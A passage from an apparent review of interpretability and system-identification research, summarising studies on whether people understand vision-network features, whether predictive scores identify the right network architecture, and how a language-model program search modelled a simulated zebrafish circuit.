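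*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. The researchers repeated the task with natural images but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out one answer without knowing what the unit detects.

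The older scores therefore overstate how well people understood the units, by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its new baseline. The correction can't simply be subtracted from the 82% that Borowski and colleagues reported for visualizations, because Colin and colleagues tested only photographs as references and used different networks.

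In their two replacement tests, participants have no wrong answer to eliminate. In one, they see a new photograph and click where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in words. Colin and colleagues applied both tests to features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers, and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance, so people could often tell where a feature was active.

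Participants' confidence did not always match how well they understood the features. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although that network had the lowest score on the clicking task and their descriptions of its features agreed least with one another. Participants saw a visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps of the active regions together, so the experiment did not measure how much the visualization contributed on its own.

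None of these experiments showed participants a spike-triggered average (STA) or the eigenvectors from a spike-triggered covariance (STC), so we don't know whether such images would help people more or less than visualizations do. A program could use a filter to choose between two photographs without a person. It would multiply each photograph by the filter and pick the one with the larger result, or the larger square for an STC filter. This would probably work poorly for deep units, since Borji and Lin's noise templates classified ImageNet photographs at close to chance.

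### Tests on systems with known answers

A description that predicts well may still be wrong about how the system works. Researchers can check this only if they already know how the system works, so some have studied an artificial system instead of the brain.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the way neuroscientists compare networks with the brain. Researchers use linear regression to predict the responses of recorded neurons from a candidate network's units, and they count the candidate that predicts best as the best model. On recordings from monkeys, this method hardly separates very different networks, whose scores beyond V1 had a standard deviation of less than 0.03.

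Han and colleagues used a known network as the target instead of a monkey's brain. The candidates were six architectures, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S and a transformer. One always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different random starting weights. The recordings had no noise and could cover 3,000 units per layer, so conditions were much better than in any real experiment.

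The correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of three of the networks. When the target was ResNet18, for example, CORnet-S sometimes predicted it best, which would have led researchers to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. In other cases, the correct architecture's lead was not statistically significant. The results also depended on which images the experimenters used. A second measure, which compares patterns of similarity between images instead of predicting single units, always ranked the correct architecture first, though sometimes narrowly.

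These comparisons between whole networks show that a high prediction score is weak evidence about mechanism, even with clean data. They didn't involve estimating a single unit's filters, so they don't show that the STA or STC fails.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tried to model 36 neural units in a simulated zebrafish larva that watches moving stripes and swims to hold its position. They knew the units' true connections. A language model wrote programs that predicted the units' activity, and an automated search kept improving the most accurate ones. The researchers trained the programs on three patterns of motion and held back a fourth.

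The best program from an unrestricted search predicted new data from the three familiar patterns almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods, but its error rose sharply on the fourth pattern. It also missed the true circuit. In the simulated fish, one group of units takes its input from an earlier group, but the program made little use of that input and relied on nonexistent connections within the later group.

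The researchers then ran the search again with a wiring diagram that gave the existing connections but not their strengths or signs. The best program from this search was much more accurate on the fourth pattern. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller, and it correctly identified which ones were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Part of that improvement came from the diagram, which ruled out false connections in advance, but the search found the signs and relative strengths itself.

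The study also includes a case where ranking models by predictive accuracy would have rejected the correct one. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input and used it to forecast its own activity. It did worse than a simple rule that predicted the average of past activity, because the circuit falls silent without input.

A unit in an ordinary image classifier is easier to model than the fish, because the image is its only input and the weights give more information than a wiring diagram. An analyst who fits a model on noise can also test it on photographs within minutes.
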